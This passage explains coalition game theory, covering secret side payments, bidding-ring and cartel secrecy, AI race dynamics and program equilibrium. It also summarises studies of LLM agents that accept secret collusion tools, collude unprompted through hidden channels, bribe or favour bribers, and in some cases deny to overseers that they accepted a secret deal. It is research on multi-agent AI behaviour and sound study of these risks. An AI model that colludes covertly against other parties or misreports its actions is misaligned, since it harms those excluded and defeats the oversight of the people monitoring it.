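Ali and Liu found that the breakaway group can't solve its problem by having the others compensate the scapegoat if the payments are public. Their example has one buyer and two suppliers. Suppose Ada needs ten loads of timber a month, each worth 1 to her, and Ben and Carla can each supply all ten at no cost.

In the core, Ada keeps the whole 10. If Carla received anything, Ada and Ben could leave her out and split her share. Ada and Carla could likewise leave Ben out if he received anything.

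Suppose instead that δ is 2/3 and the three agree that Ada keeps 4 and pays Ben and Carla 3 each. A payment of 3 every month is then worth 9 today, and 4 every month is worth 12. If Ada drops Carla and buys only from Ben, what happens next depends on how Ada and Ben split the 10.

- If Ada keeps 4 or more, the group switches permanently to the core division, in which Ben gets nothing. Ben receives at most 6, once, which is less than 9, so he refuses to take part.
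- If Ada keeps less than 4, later months go on as before. She has gained nothing by dropping Carla, so she has no reason to do it.

The general method is the same. After a breakaway, the convention punishes whichever member has gained least once the payments are counted.

### Payments that nobody else can see

Now suppose Carla can see that Ada and Ben have left her out but can't see how they split the 10. The group's response can no longer depend on the split.

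If the group always switches to the core division after a breakaway, Ada can give Ben the entire 10 this month, so he gets 10 instead of payments worth 9. She gets nothing now but 10 in every later month, which is worth 20 today instead of 12. If the group ignores breakaways, Ada and Ben have 10 to share this month instead of 7, so both can still gain.

No cleverer response would work, and the proof takes three steps.

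1. Suppose a convention gives a subgroup less in total than it can guarantee itself. If the subgroup acted as one person who cared only about the total, it could do better by going its own way in every round.
2. For a single decision-maker, if a long series of departures from a plan pays, then at least one departure would pay on its own. So after some history, the subgroup can raise its total by departing just once.
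3. The members divide the increase in secret so that each of them comes out ahead. Since nobody else sees the division, it can't affect how the group responds. Every member is then willing to depart, and the convention isn't stable.

However patient the members are, a stable convention must therefore give every subgroup that can make secret payments at least its guaranteed total, which is the lowest amount the others could hold it to if it responded as well as it could. In the timber example, Ada and Ben can guarantee themselves 10, and so can Ada and Carla. Both pairs get 10 only if Ada keeps everything.

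More generally, if outsiders can't affect what a subgroup earns by itself and every subgroup can make secret payments, only divisions in the core are stable, even with repeated play. A group with an empty core therefore has no stable convention.

### One dollar and three votes

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla divide a dollar in every round, and any two can impose any division. If secret payments are impossible, an equal split can last because whenever two members seize the dollar, the one who took the smaller share gets nothing from then on, and the other two get half each.

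With a discount factor of δ = 1/2, a third of a dollar in every round is worth $0.67 today. If two members seize a dollar together, the one with the smaller share gets at most $0.50, so one of them always refuses. The punishment holds because anyone who helps the punished member seize a dollar is the next to get nothing. The helper could gain at most $1 and would give up half a dollar in every round, which is also worth $1.

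Secret payments break this arrangement. Carla can see that Ada and Ben have outvoted her, but not who got the money, so the group has to choose a scapegoat without that information. If it always chooses Ben, Ada gives him 0.75 and keeps 0.25, and she expects later payments worth another 0.50 today. Each ends up with 0.75 instead of 0.67.

A different punishment won't save the equal split or any other division. Let a, b and c be the average amounts that Ada, Ben and Carla get. Any pair can seize the whole dollar, so every pair must get at least 1:

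a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3. The three shares add up to 1, so this reduces to 2 ≥ 3, which is false. No division satisfies all three conditions, so no convention is stable at any level of patience. Harsher threats make matters worse, because a pair that is being punished has even more to gain by seizing the next dollar.

Ali and Liu don't think this result is cause to despair about the theory. It means that every scheme of rewards and punishments will leave some pair with a reason to break it, but it doesn't predict how the three will behave.

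### When one member has a veto

If Ada has a veto, she can impose a division with either Ben or Carla, but Ben and Carla can't impose one without her. Ali and Liu compare this with the UN Security Council, where members with a veto still need the support of some members without one.

In a single round, the core gives Ada everything, because she and Ben could take any share Carla had, and she and Carla could take any share Ben had.

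If payments are public, the three can share equally by threatening to give Ada everything after any breakaway. Even if Ada offers Ben the whole dollar today to vote with her, he refuses if δ is at least 2/3, because a third of a dollar in every round is then worth at least as much to him. Patient members can sustain divisions that are much more generous to Ben and Carla, even one in which Ada gets nothing.

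With secret payments, Ada can buy Ben's vote however patient he is. At δ = 0.9, a third of a dollar in every round is worth $3.33 to him. Ada can pay him $4, using today's dollar and $3 of her own savings. The threat of giving her everything afterwards now benefits her, because it is worth $9 to her. After subtracting the $3 from her savings, she ends up with $6 instead of $3.33.

If Ada can make secret deals with both Ben and Carla, she takes the whole dollar in every round of every stable convention. If she can make them only with Ben, Carla gets nothing, but Ben can keep a share. Ada would have to pay Carla openly to help take it from him, so the group could punish that deal.

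In both the timber example and the veto example, the strongest member ends up taking everything. Under majority voting no member can do this, which leads to instability.

### Secret pay

Ali and Liu also apply the theory to wages. If everyone can see what each firm pays, workers may be able to keep wages high by refusing individual offers that would undermine the arrangement. Firms may also be able to keep wages low by agreeing not to poach one another's workers and punishing poaching with a bidding war. If only the worker and the employer know the wage, neither workers nor firms can enforce such a scheme, and only the outcomes in the core remain.

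When pay is secret in a market of identical workers, each worker earns about as much as the last one hired adds. Suppose there are three workers. The first one hired adds 10 to the total gain, the second adds 6 and the third adds 2, while a fourth would add 1. Each worker then gets between 1 and 2, so the firms get at least 12 of the total gain of 18. Workers therefore have a lot to gain from making pay public.

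If the three workers add 10, 9.5 and 9 instead, and a fourth would add 8.5, each gets between 8.5 and 9. Firms are left with at most 3 out of 28.5, and now the firms are the ones who could gain by colluding if pay were public. Openness lets people enforce agreements, including agreements at someone else's expense, but the theory doesn't determine which side would manage to collude in practice.

### What the secrecy result assumes

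The members of a breakaway group can commit to one another for only one round. In older theories, such as those of Robert Aumann and Ariel Rubinstein, a breakaway group can commit to a plan for the whole future, which makes it more powerful. Members who can pay each other in secret don't need such a long commitment. Ada can pay Ben in advance instead of promising him a share of her later gains.

She needs enough money to do so. Ali and Liu assume that members can transfer any amount and that the recipient gets all of it. If Ada had no savings in the veto example, the most she could offer Ben at δ = 0.9 would be the day's dollar, and he would refuse. The argument is also weaker if members can only offer favors that help the recipient less than they burden the giver.

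The model assumes that partners keep their bargain within the round. In the earlier junta story, Four promised to spare Three after they had removed Five together. That promise wouldn't be binding in this model because it concerns a later round, so Four would have to pay Three in advance instead. Breakaway partners may also cheat one another immediately. For the case without side payments, Ali and Liu checked a stricter definition, which counts a breakaway only if no smaller group inside it would want to betray the rest. This didn't change which outcomes patient players can sustain.

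Undoing a coalition requires only limited secrecy, because everyone can see who has broken away and what they did, and only the payments between them are hidden. When James Meehan left his Massachusetts law firm, his partners knew who had gone with him, but they might not have known what he had promised each of them.

The model also assumes that those who made a secret payment don't let it influence what they do later, and that nobody informs on them. In practice, Ben might take Ada's money and then tell Carla. Ali and Liu examined a version in which players can report secret payments, and found that subgroups could still guarantee themselves the same totals in the equilibria they studied. They call this result preliminary because theorists don't yet have good tools for groups whose members know different things about past deals.

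The final assumption is that a breakaway group can't change what everyone expects to happen next. In *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, Miller and Watson (2025) drop this assumption and model an inner circle that keeps renegotiating the plan for the whole group. Outsiders don't take part in these talks, so the inner circle can't credibly promise them anything beyond the next renegotiation. If it renegotiates every round, it can reward outsiders only by paying them directly. An inner circle may therefore weaken a group's promises even when all its payments are public.

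### Whether AI agents accept a secret advantage

The theory shows when a secret deal would be advantageous, but not whether a given partner would accept one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave this choice to agents built on twelve language models. In each four-player game, they offered one player a secret tool, either a private channel to a partner or strategic hints for the two of them. In the standard offer, they told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

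An agent that accepted the offer chose a partner, who received a separate invitation. The tool became active only if both agreed, and either could refuse without penalty. The experimenters made each offer 500 times to the smallest models and 100 times to the others.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every standard offer. But acceptance depended heavily on how the experimenters described the tool. The table shows how often some of the models accepted the private channel.

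| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 62% |

The neutral description still presented access as private and exclusive, but left out the unfairness. Both models that had refused before often accepted this version. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. Later, when some of the newer models thought only their public report was visible, they denied having accepted.

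A refusal may not be evidence of concern for fairness either. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools that were openly available to all players. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it was distinguishing fair offers from unfair ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds.

The agents' instructions also mattered for some models. When the experimenters stopped telling agents to maximize their points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the private channel. The eight models with publicly available weights answered as before. In a sample of 40 explanations for accepting, GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the advantage was unfair but gave winning as its reason.

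An agent that accepts a secret deal can form an alliance only if its chosen partner also agrees. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of hints, but only 3% of those offers led to a working alliance, because 97% of the time it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused. One agent that reliably refuses can therefore block many alliances, but only as long as the others keep choosing it.

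### What the alliances did

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play two games to see how agents used the tools. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge runs a growing risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and they can freeze one another for a few steps.

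When allies in Liar's Bar had a private channel, their rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. Roughly three quarters of their 1,869 private messages included a pact not to challenge each other, and about four fifths revealed the sender's cards.

In Cleanup, the allies kept earning while the other players' scores almost stopped rising. On a scale where 1 means all players earned the same, equality was 0.94 without tools, 0.79 with secret hints and 0.67 with the private channel.

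The allies in Liar's Bar received hints not to challenge each other, whereas the agents in the games with a private channel worked out their pacts themselves. These results come from small, older models and three random seeds, and may not hold for the strongest current models.

A more basic problem is that the game's designer offered the private channel in the standard version, so an agent might reasonably have treated it as part of the game. When the experimenters removed this detail, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time, but most of the other models that had accepted it still did.

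### Secret channels among agents with a shared goal

The players in those games were rivals, so an ally had an obvious reason to help its partner against the rest. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were supposed to share a goal, such as dividing up software tasks or arranging transfers of hospital patients. The agents discussed the plan on a shared message board, then each chose what to do. As a test, the researchers also gave two of them a secret channel.

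Nakamura and colleagues count a subgroup as colluding if its choices make the whole group's result worse by at least a set amount. If a team would normally score 10 but scores 7 after two members privately pick their own tasks, the shortfall is 3. The measure can also use how much the two members gained relative to the others. Separately, another language model reads their messages and judges whether they were colluding.

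The researchers need both measures because agents' actions can differ from their words. They found cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that did the group no harm. Someone who read only the messages would overstate the damage in such cases, but looking only at the results would miss the attempt, and might also miss a plan that failed only because it was badly coordinated.

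Most of the nineteen models in the study showed some tendency to collude once they had a secret channel, even though nobody had told them to pursue a separate goal. Nakamura and colleagues call this *unprompted collusion*.

The term covers some fairly mild behavior. In one example, an agent uses the secret channel to claim a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another so they don't duplicate work. When the researchers gave the agents a hidden goal, the messages were much more plainly collusive, with one agent proposing to steer the heavy work toward the others.

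A poor group result doesn't prove that two agents meant to cause it, since they may have chosen badly. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing the result with what the same system achieved without collusion, and by reading the messages. They did not directly measure whether the models realized they were being tested. The secret channel in their experiment stands in for any private route between agents, and they don't claim that real systems usually contain such a channel.

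## When seeing more makes cooperation harder

Secret payments and private channels help a few members at the expense of the rest. Making everything visible often protects the group, but it can also backfire. Information that exposes one betrayer can help another time a betrayal. Fast news can lead each member to wait for someone else to act first. Members who see others misbehave may also give up or join in.

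### Information that helps the betrayer

Since a 1964 paper by George Stigler, most economists have believed that a cartel works better when its members can see one another's prices and sales, because they can catch secret price cuts more easily. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes cartels that deliberately showed their members less. In a European cartel for isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed a calculator around the table. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so every firm saw the total and could work out its own share, but not anyone else's. A cartel in copper plumbing tubes first used a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries, then switched to a statistics bureau that returned only totals. Both cartels were plainly illegal, so they probably weren't hiding this information from their members to comply with antitrust law.

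Sugaya and Wolitzky separate three effects of information. It makes cheating easier to detect and helps the cartel set the right price, but it also helps a member plan a more profitable betrayal. The earlier condition for deterring a hidden betrayal held the gain from cheating fixed. If more information raises that gain as well as the chance of detection, the cartel may become less stable.

In their main model, each firm has a home market, where it can produce most cheaply, and the firms agree to stay out of one another's markets. Three assumptions remove the usual benefits of openness:

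- A firm always notices when another firm enters its home market.
- It can set its best price at home without knowing about conditions elsewhere.
- It can see the other firms' costs, which lets it punish an intruder as harshly as possible.

Under these assumptions, cartel members can use further information about other markets only to decide when and how to invade them. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that learning more about one another never reduces the patience the cartel needs, and increases it under some further technical conditions.

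For example, suppose Ada and Carla each sell one roof a month in their own towns, at no cost. The best price is 8 in a good month and 4 in a bad one. Good and bad months are equally likely and independent across towns, so each seller earns an average of 6 a month while the agreement lasts. If Carla undercuts Ada in Ada's town, the agreement ends and both earn nothing from then on. Carla would therefore lose future earnings worth 6δ/(1 − δ), where δ is her discount factor.

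If Carla can't tell whether Ada's town is having a good month, a price just under 4 earns her almost 4 for certain, and a price just under 8 earns her almost 8 half the time. Her average gain is about 4 either way, so she stays loyal if δ is at least 0.4. If the two share their order books, Carla can wait for a good month in Ada's town and take almost 8, so she stays loyal only if δ is at least 0.57.

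Ada and Carla can't rely on an agreement to ignore the order books, because nobody can stop Carla from privately using what she has read. Such an agreement can work in a group whose members act only on information that they all share. An earlier result by Michihiro Kandori shows that better information can't hurt a group like this, because it can always agree to act as if it knew less.

### How much a cartel should see

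Monitoring also has benefits, because real firms can't always tell when a rival has entered their market. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, better monitoring helps cartel members notice an intruder, but it also helps them judge whether a rival's market is worth invading. The cartel in that example is most stable with a moderate amount of monitoring.

With no monitoring, nobody notices an intruder who fails to make a sale, so a failed attempt goes unpunished. With perfect monitoring, a firm knows exactly when to invade. With partial monitoring, an intruder may be caught without having sold anything. The best amount of monitoring is lower when demand changes slowly, because a would-be intruder can then learn more from old information. In another example, where information about demand also helps firms set prices in their home markets, more patient cartels should have more of this information.

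Openness can make cooperation harder even if costs and demand never change. Suppose a firm has to charge a low price in some months to keep a rival out, and will do so only if it can charge a high price the following month. A rival that sees the low price knows a high one is coming, so it enters then. If only a go-between knows which months will have high prices, the rival never thinks a high price is more than 50% likely, so it stays out. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though a more complicated arrangement would widen the range.

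The evidence from real cartels is weaker than the theory. Of four European cartels that relied heavily on sharing only totals rather than each firm's figures, three had divided up the market, compared with ten of twenty others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Firms may also have preferred totals because they didn't like giving their own figures to competitors. However, some cartels had outsiders audit their members' books, so they could have obtained accurate figures for each firm.

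### The bid that the losers never saw

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) studies a bidding ring that hid a single number from its members. In the Japanese town of Kumatori, a little over twenty contractors took turns winning construction contracts, which went to the lowest sealed bid. In August 2006 the town invited five of them to bid on a housing complex about seventeen times the size of their usual contracts. The head of the ring wanted his own firm, Imakatsu Construction, to win. The contract's size gave the other four an unusually strong reason to break the agreement.

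Court records describe the precautions. After the town handed out the building plans, an employee of the contractors' association collected them and kept them until the day before the auction, which made it hard for the others to estimate costs. The ring usually told losers two days before the auction what to bid. This time a go-between waited until the day of the auction to show each of them a slip of paper with a number above 700 million yen. He didn't reveal Imakatsu's bid, which was 630 million. The other bids ranged from 705 to 723 million.

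Imakatsu could have asked for over 70 million yen more and still won. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4% of the reserve price (the most the town would pay). In the ring's other auctions, the gap averaged under 1% and was always below 4%. According to the court, the organizers set the losing bids that high to make it hard for the other bidders to guess the winning bid.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose it is Ada's turn to win a contract, and the highest price the town will accept would give her a profit of 8. If Ben undercuts her, the ring collapses and he loses future contracts that are worth 5 to him today. If Ben knows Ada's bid, she can't ask for a profit above 5, because he would then gain more from undercutting her than he would lose.

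Now suppose Ada draws her bid at random and keeps it secret. She asks for a profit of 8 with probability 5/8, and 5 otherwise. Ben can ask for just under 8 and win only when Ada has asked for 8, or ask for just under 5 and always win. Either way he earns about 5 on average, which is no more than he would lose by defecting, so he has no reason to defect. Ada's average profit rises from 5 to about 6.9.

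Ada would rather ask for 8 every time, and she could still win if the losing bids were high enough. But if Ben expected this, he would undercut her. The scheme therefore needs a go-between who knows what she drew and can end the arrangement if she doesn't follow the draw.

In the journal version of the paper, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner fitted their model to the ring's bids and estimated that randomizing may raise profits by about 56%. The direct evidence comes from one auction, but the court's findings include the organizers' motives, which researchers normally have to guess. The losers knew who was supposed to win and what they themselves had to bid. The winner hid only his intended bid, because a defector most needed to know it.

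### Waiting for the other side to stop

In January 2026 the heads of the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favor a pause in AI development if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why firms with this preference might still not stop.

Two firms are developing a technology. Developing it further raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm can stop and still earn from what it has already built, but it can't start again. Once the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. Their situation is then more like the stag hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

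In this race, faster news about a rival helps firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for too long before its rival reacted, and would still be exposed to the disaster.

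Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust here is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. Two willing firms can stop in either of two ways, and faster news affects each way differently.

Two firms can agree to stop together on a certain date. Each is then tempted to keep developing past that date and stop only after hearing that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation, because a firm can get confirmation after only a short and fairly safe delay.

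Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. This is more attractive when news travels faster, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers can be read as annual rates. Future payoffs are discounted at 10% a year and the disaster arrives at a rate of one a year. Developing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% a year and erodes its rival's at 25%. News of a stop arrives at a certain rate, and the average delay is 1 divided by that rate. At a rate of 0.5, or an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

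- **Low trust, below about 9%.** In every equilibrium, both firms race until the disaster.
- **Medium trust, from about 9% to 17%.** Willing firms may all stop at once, but it is also an equilibrium for nobody to stop.
- **High trust, above about 17%.** Stopping together is still an equilibrium. It also pays to stop first if the rival is likely enough to hold out, which limits the chance that two willing firms race forever. This limit falls with the square of the odds that the rival is willing.

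These thresholds are low because the disaster is so likely that even a small chance of stopping together is valuable.

Now suppose the odds that the rival is willing to stop are only 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to three news rates. Payoffs are in years of current profit, so stopping together for certain would be worth 10.

| News rate (average delay) | Stop on the agreed date | Skip the date and wait for news | Stop first | Race forever |
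|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (40 months) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 (12 months) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 (6 months) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two payoff columns are for a willing rival that stops on the agreed date, and the last two are for one that keeps going until it learns that the firm has stopped.

When news is slow, keeping to the date is better than skipping it. Once the rate of news passes about 0.43, skipping the date is better, so the agreement no longer holds. Stopping first becomes better than racing only when the rate reaches about 1.79. Between these two rates, neither way of stopping works, and both firms race until the disaster. Shortening the monitoring delay from 40 months to 12 would therefore destroy the only form of cooperation available to them.

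A rate above 1.79 doesn't guarantee success either. At a rate of 2, the model shows only that two willing firms race forever at most about 90% of the time in any equilibrium. Even with instant news, this limit is still about 30%.

These results concern how quickly a firm learns what its rival has already done. A firm that could inspect its rival's decision procedure could learn, before stopping, whether the rival would follow. The results also depend on stopping being permanent. If a firm could restart, the threat of doing so might persuade its rival to stop earlier, a possibility Fudenberg and Koh are still investigating.

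### When everyone can see the bribes

Openness can also change what members think they can get away with. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports 4,320 games among LLM agents in which members could bribe the agent in charge of punishing them. Baltaji and Varshney adapted the game from earlier research with human players, which showed that measures against corruption can backfire.

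Five agents played for fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent received 10 points and could put some of them into a common project. Each point contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every agent, depending on the game, so the group gained by contributing but each agent did better by keeping its points. One agent was the leader throughout and could fine the others. Fined points disappeared, so heavy punishment meant a large loss for the group.

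Baltaji and Varshney compared three versions of the game. In the first, the leader could only fine members. In the second, members could also offer points to the leader or to one another. In the third, one member followed a script, contributing nothing and offering the leader one point every round. The researchers ran each version with and without a public record of earlier contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines. Notes sent with the offers stayed private.

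Apart from the scripted agent, all the agents in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Every agent had instructions to maximize its own earnings. Some leaders also had to maximize the group's earnings, and some of these had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. The table shows how the public record changed the group's earnings in the two versions with payments.

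| Model | Leader's goal | Without the scripted briber | With the scripted briber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | no clear change | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group earnings first | no clear change | no clear change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | no clear change | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | no clear change | −6.1% |
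| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Bribery worked in the Luna groups. When the leader pursued only its own earnings and there was no public record, members who contributed nothing and offered nothing paid an average fine of 7.7 points. Those who contributed nothing but offered the leader a payment were fined only 1.8. Leaders instructed to put the group first were also lenient to bribers, with average fines of 2.3 and 0.7.

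Members could also see from a public record of these fines that bribes worked. Without a scripted briber, offers to self-interested Luna leaders quadrupled and contributions fell by 22%. With the scripted briber, contributions halved, from 6.3 points per member to 3.2. Members could not replace the leader, so those who saw corruption could only put up with it, contribute less or offer bribes themselves.

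Claude Haiku 5.5 members almost never offered bribes, and their leaders gave bribers no comparable advantage. Even so, with the scripted briber present, the public record lowered average contributions by 17% under self-interested leaders and by 38% under leaders who put the group first. Seeing that one member never contributed may have been enough to make others in these groups contribute less, even if the leader was fining that member.

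The scripted agent contributed nothing, so some loss was unavoidable. Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much the group would have lost if everyone else had behaved as before. For self-interested Luna leaders, the actual loss exceeded this benchmark by 2.3% of earnings without the record and by 12.1% with it, so most of the extra loss under disclosure came from how the other agents reacted.

The record helped more when there was less misconduct to reveal. In Haiku groups with leaders who put the group first and no scripted briber, the record raised earnings, and members contributed 44% more. When payments were impossible, Luna groups with self-interested leaders earned about 98 points a round with the record and 93 without it, although the paper does not test this difference.

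The record showed contributions, bribes and fines together, so the experiment can't isolate which disclosure caused the harm. The scripted agent also never changed its offer, so the games didn't test how leaders would handle a briber that learned from its fines.

### Remembering every betrayal

Seeing more of a group's past can also make cooperation harder. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew there was a high chance of another round, usually 99%. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

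Agents that couldn't see any past rounds often defected, as expected of players who can't reward or punish each other. Agents usually cooperated most when they could see a few rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see eighty. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher at every history length.

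Liu and colleagues attribute this to defections that lead to retaliation, with both then staying visible for many rounds. A short history makes agents forgive, much as human partners do when they agree to retaliate for only five rounds. To check that the length of the text wasn't the cause, the researchers replaced the real history with invented cooperative records of the same length, and cooperation largely recovered.

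In the combinations where cooperation survived, the agents referred more often to future benefits in their written reasoning. The researchers then trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of such reasoning from a single game. When it could see eighty rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But nearly all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

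The models in the study are small or old by current standards. *Coopshift* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the decline grows with post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training therefore may not remove the problem.

### Names that create factions

A group can also divide when its members know who the others are. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had nine to twenty-five agents from up to five model families, such as Qwen and Gemma, play games in which they had to reach a common decision. In one, they had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. No agent gained anything from favoring its own family.

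When agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions along those lines. Success fell from 96% to 81%, and groups took about 30% more rounds to decide. The same kind of split appeared when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colors, so the agents were reacting to the labels rather than to real similarities in behavior.

Agents without family labels could still tell one another apart, which members need to do to reward or punish individuals, so this doesn't mean that groups work better when members are anonymous. The harmful information was which subgroup each agent supposedly belonged to. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding these labels from the agents but not from whoever runs the system.

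### Channels that carry cheating and complaints

Davide Paglieri and colleagues studied groups of AI research agents in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Baltaji and Varshney's summary, channels that everyone could read helped cheating spread, but also let honest agents detect the fraud, organize against it and enforce norms.

Public messages raised cooperation much more than private ones in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which tested six somewhat older models. Groups of five agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Without a manager, agents contributed something 59% of the time when they couldn't talk, 70% when they could send only private messages, and 92% when they could send only public ones. Adding private messages to public ones left the average at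 92%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, private messages alone lowered the cooperation rate from 55.5% to 31.5%.

Openness about punishment also helped. In groups with an elected manager who could punish members, agents from most of the models broke more promises about their contributions when the punishments were anonymous. Baltaji and Varshney also cite the study as evidence that fully disclosing the group's results made leaders keep their promises. Unlike the members in the bribery games, these agents could vote their manager out, but it is unclear how much this mattered because groups running on a single model never did so in 27 elections.

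## Agents that can read one another's decision procedures

Promises, records, faces and sales figures don't fully reveal what a partner has decided. Software might reveal it. If Ada and Carla each hand the decision to a program, and each program can read the other before acting, Ada's program can find Carla's intention in the code of Carla's program.

### A program that cooperates only with its copies

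In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this idea *program equilibrium*. Suppose Ada and Carla play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other and then cooperates or defects. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Carla submits anything else, Ada's program defects and Carla gets at most 0, so she has no reason to switch. Cooperation is now an equilibrium in a game with only one round.

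Defection dominated cooperation in the ordinary game because Carla could change her action while Ada's stayed the same, but here she can't change her program without changing what Ada's program reads. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a copy-checking program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs, which shows that copy-checking can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by acting independently and that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit it to. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best reply to itself.

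The copy-only program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. Two firms that independently wrote the same rule would almost certainly get 0 each, because their code would differ. Ada could give her program a list of acceptable texts, but then she would have to decide in advance whom to trust, without the program's help.

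### Cooperating because of a proof

It would be better if Ada's program could predict what Carla's will do, however Carla has written it. Ada's program could run Carla's to find out, but if Carla's program also runs Ada's, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof about the other program instead of running it. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which limits the length of the proofs it considers so that the search always ends. No program can exploit DUPOC as long as DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements, because DUPOC cooperates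 only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate too.

When two DUPOCs meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If the limit on proof length is high enough, both find a proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% expected the search to fail and both programs to defect.

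The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, whenever a proof system can prove the statement *if X has a proof, then X is true*, it can also prove X. Here, X is the statement "both programs cooperate". It follows from the code of the two DUPOCs that if X has a short enough proof, both will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

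The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, and S together with the fact that it has a proof implies that both cooperate. So they can also prove that both cooperate.
3. Both programs cooperate if they find such a proof. It follows that if S has a proof, both cooperate. This is exactly what S asserts, so the reasoning up to here is a proof of S.
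4. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem supplies a proof of mutual defection. This happens even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC, in that it never defects against a program that would have cooperated.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for the proof system they use. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

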